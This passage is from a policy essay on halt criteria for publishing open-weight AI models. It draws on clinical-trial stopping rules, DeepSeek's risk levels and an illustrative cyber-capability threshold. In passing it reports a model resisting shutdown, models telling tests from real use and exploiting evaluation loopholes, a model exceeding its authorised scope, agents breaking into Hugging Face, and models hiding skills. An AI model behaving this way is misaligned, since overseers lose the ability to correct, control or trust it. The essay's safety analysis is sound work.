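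Statisticians solve this with stopping boundaries, which set a stricter standard for each check so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same standard every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a standard that is very strict early on and relaxes later. For five checks, a result counts only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme this often:

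| Check | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Many large trials also have an independent monitoring committee. Its members see how each group of patients is doing, but the company paying for the trial does not, so the company can't adjust the standard to suit the results. The committee can also recommend stopping because of a side effect that no boundary covers.

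The error to worry about in a model release is passing a dangerous model. Each extra test gives such a model another chance to pass, so a developer that can retest without limit needs a stricter standard for each test.

### Where the comparison fails

Once a developer has published weights, halting the release affects only the next stage, because people keep using the weights they already have. While the developer still hosts the model and can end access, a halt is more like stopping a clinical trial, after which patients stop taking the drug.

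Trials also record what happens to each patient and compare the results with a control group, whereas a developer has no such record of how people use the model on their own machines. In a release staged by size, the model also changes between checks, so the developer can't simply combine the results as a trial could with five checks on one drug.

Early checks in a trial can be strict because the researchers will have more data later. A developer can also collect more data while it hosts the model, but it cannot correct a mistake after it publishes the weights. The step from hosted access to published weights therefore needs the strictest standard, regardless of when it happens.

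### What a usable criterion states

A criterion has to be specific enough that two people with the same results would reach the same decision. That requires eight things:

- An indicator, such as how often the model completes a simulated attack. People could disagree about whether a result shows "dangerous cyber capability".
- A threshold that separates results that halt the release from results that permit it. If there is a gap between the two, the criterion should cover that as well.
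- A method, including the exact version of the model, whether testers retrain it, and the tools and computing power it gets.
- A minimum detection power, meaning the chance that the test would catch a model at the danger level. Without this, a developer could pass its model by running a test too small to find anything.
- The people who measure, and what they stand to gain from the result.
- The people who decide, and whether anyone can overrule them.
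- A deadline for the evidence and another for the decision.
- A rule for missing evidence. If the tests are late or inconclusive, the developer either publishes anyway or waits, and the criterion should say which.

The last rule may matter most, because evidence is often missing. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that nine leading Chinese AI companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of the 857 models examined.

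Stating all eight in public also lets outsiders check the decision, which OpenAI's unpublished thresholds for gpt-oss did not.

### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing systemic risk. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company classifies each model separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that ranks low overall can therefore reach the top level in one area.

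| Level | Capability in the risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass on the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, strict safeguards, tests without service-level filters, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
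| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

The policy handles some of the eight items well. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model through the website or to other software does not automatically permit DeepSeek to publish the weights. At L3, the company has to demonstrate a margin before it can publish, so the weights stay private if evidence is missing. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) adds that each risk estimate records severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and the marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. The cumulative record could reveal small increases that add up over successive releases.

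The thresholds are harder to use. Actualno reports that DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The company documents the L3 margin internally, and 程 lists quantifying it as an unsolved problem. The model card for each release must summarise the test results and the reasons for the decision, but readers can't check that explanation against a number DeepSeek named beforehand. Press accounts of the policy also mention no minimum detection power or deadline.

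The test without filters covers only part of what an attacker can do. It turns off the filters that DeepSeek runs around its hosted model but leaves the refusals trained into the model, so a stricter policy would also require DeepSeek to retrain the model to remove them before testing. TechNode and *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) report that every candidate for open weights undergoes the test, while 程 lists it as a condition of L2.

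A requirement to consider a staged release is also weak, because the company can reject the option and still comply. A stronger rule would require a hosted stage unless the committee published its reasons for skipping it.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek has specified who decides, but every regular member works for a company that may gain from publishing.

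If the committee finds the risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). With the last two options, a developer loses less by admitting that its model failed, but the changed version needs the same tests as the original.

### Levels that depend on other companies

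DeepSeek's levels also change when other developers release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the frontier is at 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. The new model is L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model becomes L1 and no longer needs red-line analysis or committee approval, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

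An L3 model can become L2 in the same way if a closed developer raises the frontier. The red lines could provide a fixed limit, but only for models that undergo the analysis. A developer could avoid this problem by applying its red lines at every level and using the comparison with competitors only to decide how much extra testing to do.

### Who carried out DeepSeek's latest assessment

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee agreed in advance that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. These terms gave Concordia more independence than METR had when it reviewed the gpt-oss study.

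The arrangement still has two weaknesses. Concordia has a formal cooperation agreement with DeepSeek, according to Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI*, so it may hope for more work. DeepSeek had also released the model in August, three months before the assessment came out. The findings, which include cases where the model resisted attempts to shut it down, can inform later releases but could not have halted this one. Tencent's timing was better. In November it brought in two outside companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, to assess its Hy4 model before publishing the weights.

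### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights. To qualify, a model must pose acceptable risk both in its original form and after other people have removed its refusals or retrained it to do harm.

In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, it suspends the release until it has reassessed the model. If a model enters the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues say mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem.

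To judge whether a model crosses a threshold, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how much harm society can absorb. The model crosses the threshold when the first three together could lead to harm beyond that limit. The same model could therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next if defences improve. Thinking Machines similarly writes that a model held back today can become less risky as its surroundings change.

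This is a sensible theory of risk but a poor halt criterion. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful people could put the same model in different zones. A developer that wanted to publish could also argue that society had become more resilient, and resilience is much harder to measure than a model's performance on a test. A developer could make the zones more usable by turning the framework's red lines for each type of harm into numerical thresholds before testing, then letting holistic judgement move a model only to a stricter zone.

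In a July 2026 post, Thinking Machines promised stop conditions but didn't specify any. Even a specific framework has limited value if the developer doesn't report how its models measured up to it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta had released the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit the company to disclosing one.

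### A specimen for the move from hosted access to weights

The sample criterion below covers only cyber capability, and a developer would need a separate one for biology or fraud. The numbers are illustrative. The 20% limit comes from the earlier example on step size.

| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to publish the weights of one exact version after 16 weeks of hosted access. Any further training requires a new test. |
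| Indicator | How often the model takes over a simulated corporate network, a task of about 20 hours for a human expert. |
| Threshold | 6 or fewer successes in 60 attempts permit publication. 7 or more halt it. |
| Method | Testers remove the refusals, spend up to $1 million retraining the model for hacking, and give it standard tools and 100 million tokens per attempt. Each attempt uses a different version of the network, which the developer has not seen. |
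| Minimum detection power | At least a 95% chance of halting a model whose true success rate is 20%. |
| Evidence from hosted use | One confirmed case of a comparable attack on a real organisation halts publication. Finding none is not a reason to proceed. The monitoring team must also detect at least 32 of 50 planted accounts. |
| Who measures | One outside team retrains the model and another runs the attempts. The developer pays both in advance, and both can publish their results. |
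| Who decides | A panel of five, three of them from outside the company. The company can withhold a model the panel approves, but can't publish one it rejects. |
| Deadline | Testing ends in week 12, the panel decides by week 14, and the weights stay private until at least week 16. |
| Missing evidence | The model stays hosted. No publication date takes effect automatically. |

The criterion allows at most six successes in 60 attempts (10%), half the limit, because a model could score below its true rate by luck. A model with a true success rate of 20% would average 12 successes and would get six or fewer only about 3% of the time. A model with a true rate of 5% would pass 97% of the time.

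A model with a true rate of 10% would pass only 61% of the time, though it is well below the limit. With 120 attempts and a maximum of 16 successes, it would pass about nine times in ten, while a model at the limit would still almost always fail. At about $85 per attempt, the price of a long run on Opus 4.6, the extra 60 attempts would add about $5,100, far less than the retraining budget. If a strict criterion stops safe models, the developer can often fix the problem by paying for more attempts.

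These calculations assume independent attempts, so the testers should vary the obstacles from one version of the network to the next.

The planted accounts test whether the monitoring works. A team that detects no more than half of such accounts would find 32 or more of the 50 only about 3% of the time. Even if the team passes this test and finds little misuse during the hosted stage, that isn't evidence of safety, because the hosted stage can't reveal people who are waiting for the weights.

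A developer whose model fails will want to change it and retest it, which brings back the problem of repeated checks. If the changes made no difference, a model at the 20% limit would have about a 14% chance of passing at least one of five tests with the same threshold. The specimen could allow one retest, with a maximum of five successes instead of six. Such a model would then have about a 4% chance of passing either test.

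### Harms that nobody listed

Criteria set in advance can't include a harm that nobody expected. A developer might also ignore a new warning because the model has already met the criteria.

The people who decide should be able to halt a release for a reason not on the list, but such a reason should never justify proceeding. The specimen lets the company withhold a model that the panel has approved. The panel should also be free to halt a release for unlisted reasons, much as a clinical trial's monitoring committee can respond to an unexpected side effect.

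The freedom to halt for unlisted reasons makes the process more likely to withhold safe models, and a nervous company could use it to delay indefinitely. One remedy is to have such a halt expire after, say, 30 days unless the panel turns the concern into a new criterion with its own test. The objection is still strongest for harms that take years to appear, because they would not appear before any practical deadline.

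### Training the model to pass

Once a developer knows which test decides the release, it can improve the score without making the model safer. It might train the model to fail at one kind of network attack while leaving similar skills intact. The score may also overstate the model's safety without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

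A developer can publish the threshold and method while outsiders keep the test tasks secret. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to Actualno. Testers can check whether such a reduction is real by measuring how much retraining it takes to reverse it, since a model that has only learned to hide a skill may recover it quickly.

No single indicator can fully prevent a developer from training to the test. A second test that the developer learns about only after submitting the final model would make training to the first less useful. It would also make a safe model more likely to fail at least one test, so the panel should set both thresholds together.

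### When a competitor publishes first

Keeping to a threshold can achieve little if weights that would fail it are already public. But if a developer can change its threshold whenever a competitor acts, the threshold doesn't really limit what the developer releases.

It can avoid this by writing the exception before the stage begins. In the specimen, the panel could allow publication above the threshold under these conditions:

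1. The competitor's weights are already public. An announcement or a rumour doesn't count.
2. The same outside teams retrain and test the competitor's model with the same budget.
3. The competitor's model succeeds at least 18 times in 60 attempts, which a model at the 20% limit would do only about 4% of the time.
4. The developer's model does no better.

The panel would then publish its reasons, and the 20% limit would still apply to the next model, so that one exception doesn't lead to another. A developer that never wants to contribute to cumulative risk can leave the exception out, but it should expect the most pressure to add one just after a competitor's release.

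### Whether a developer will keep its promise

A company that writes its own criteria can usually rewrite them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company has the most reason to avoid pausing.

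That September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence than any written pledge that test results can stop a release, because OpenAI gave up a release it wanted.

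But the shelving doesn't show that a criterion set in advance caused it. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and might have released the model under less scrutiny. Anthropic's change of policy didn't rule out delays. 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

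These delays suggest that companies will sometimes stop without a binding rule. But the delays were voluntary, so the companies can end them when they like, and outsiders have no threshold against which to judge the decision. The delays also all involved models the companies still controlled. A developer that released weights after promising not to could not undo the release by reinstating the promise.

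刘 doubts whether companies will strictly follow voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests. A developer can make a change harder in several ways:

- It can apply a looser criterion only to models whose hosted stage has not yet begun.
- It can publish the old and new versions together, with reasons, before it sees the next set of results.
- It can report how the latest model would have done under the old version.
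- It can sign a contract that lets the outside members of the panel publish their vote even if the company ignores it.

None of these would prevent a company from publishing weights it holds. A contract with a financial penalty would deter this somewhat, but only if the penalty exceeded what the company expected to gain. A regulator with the power to prohibit publication could do more, but it would also have to resist pressure to loosen the threshold.

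A developer should still be able to correct a criterion that turns out to be wrong. If testers find that the simulated network is much easier than a real one, a 20% limit on that test may block the release of models that pose little risk. The developer can run a better test on the current model, but the panel should approve the new test's threshold before anyone sees the model's score.
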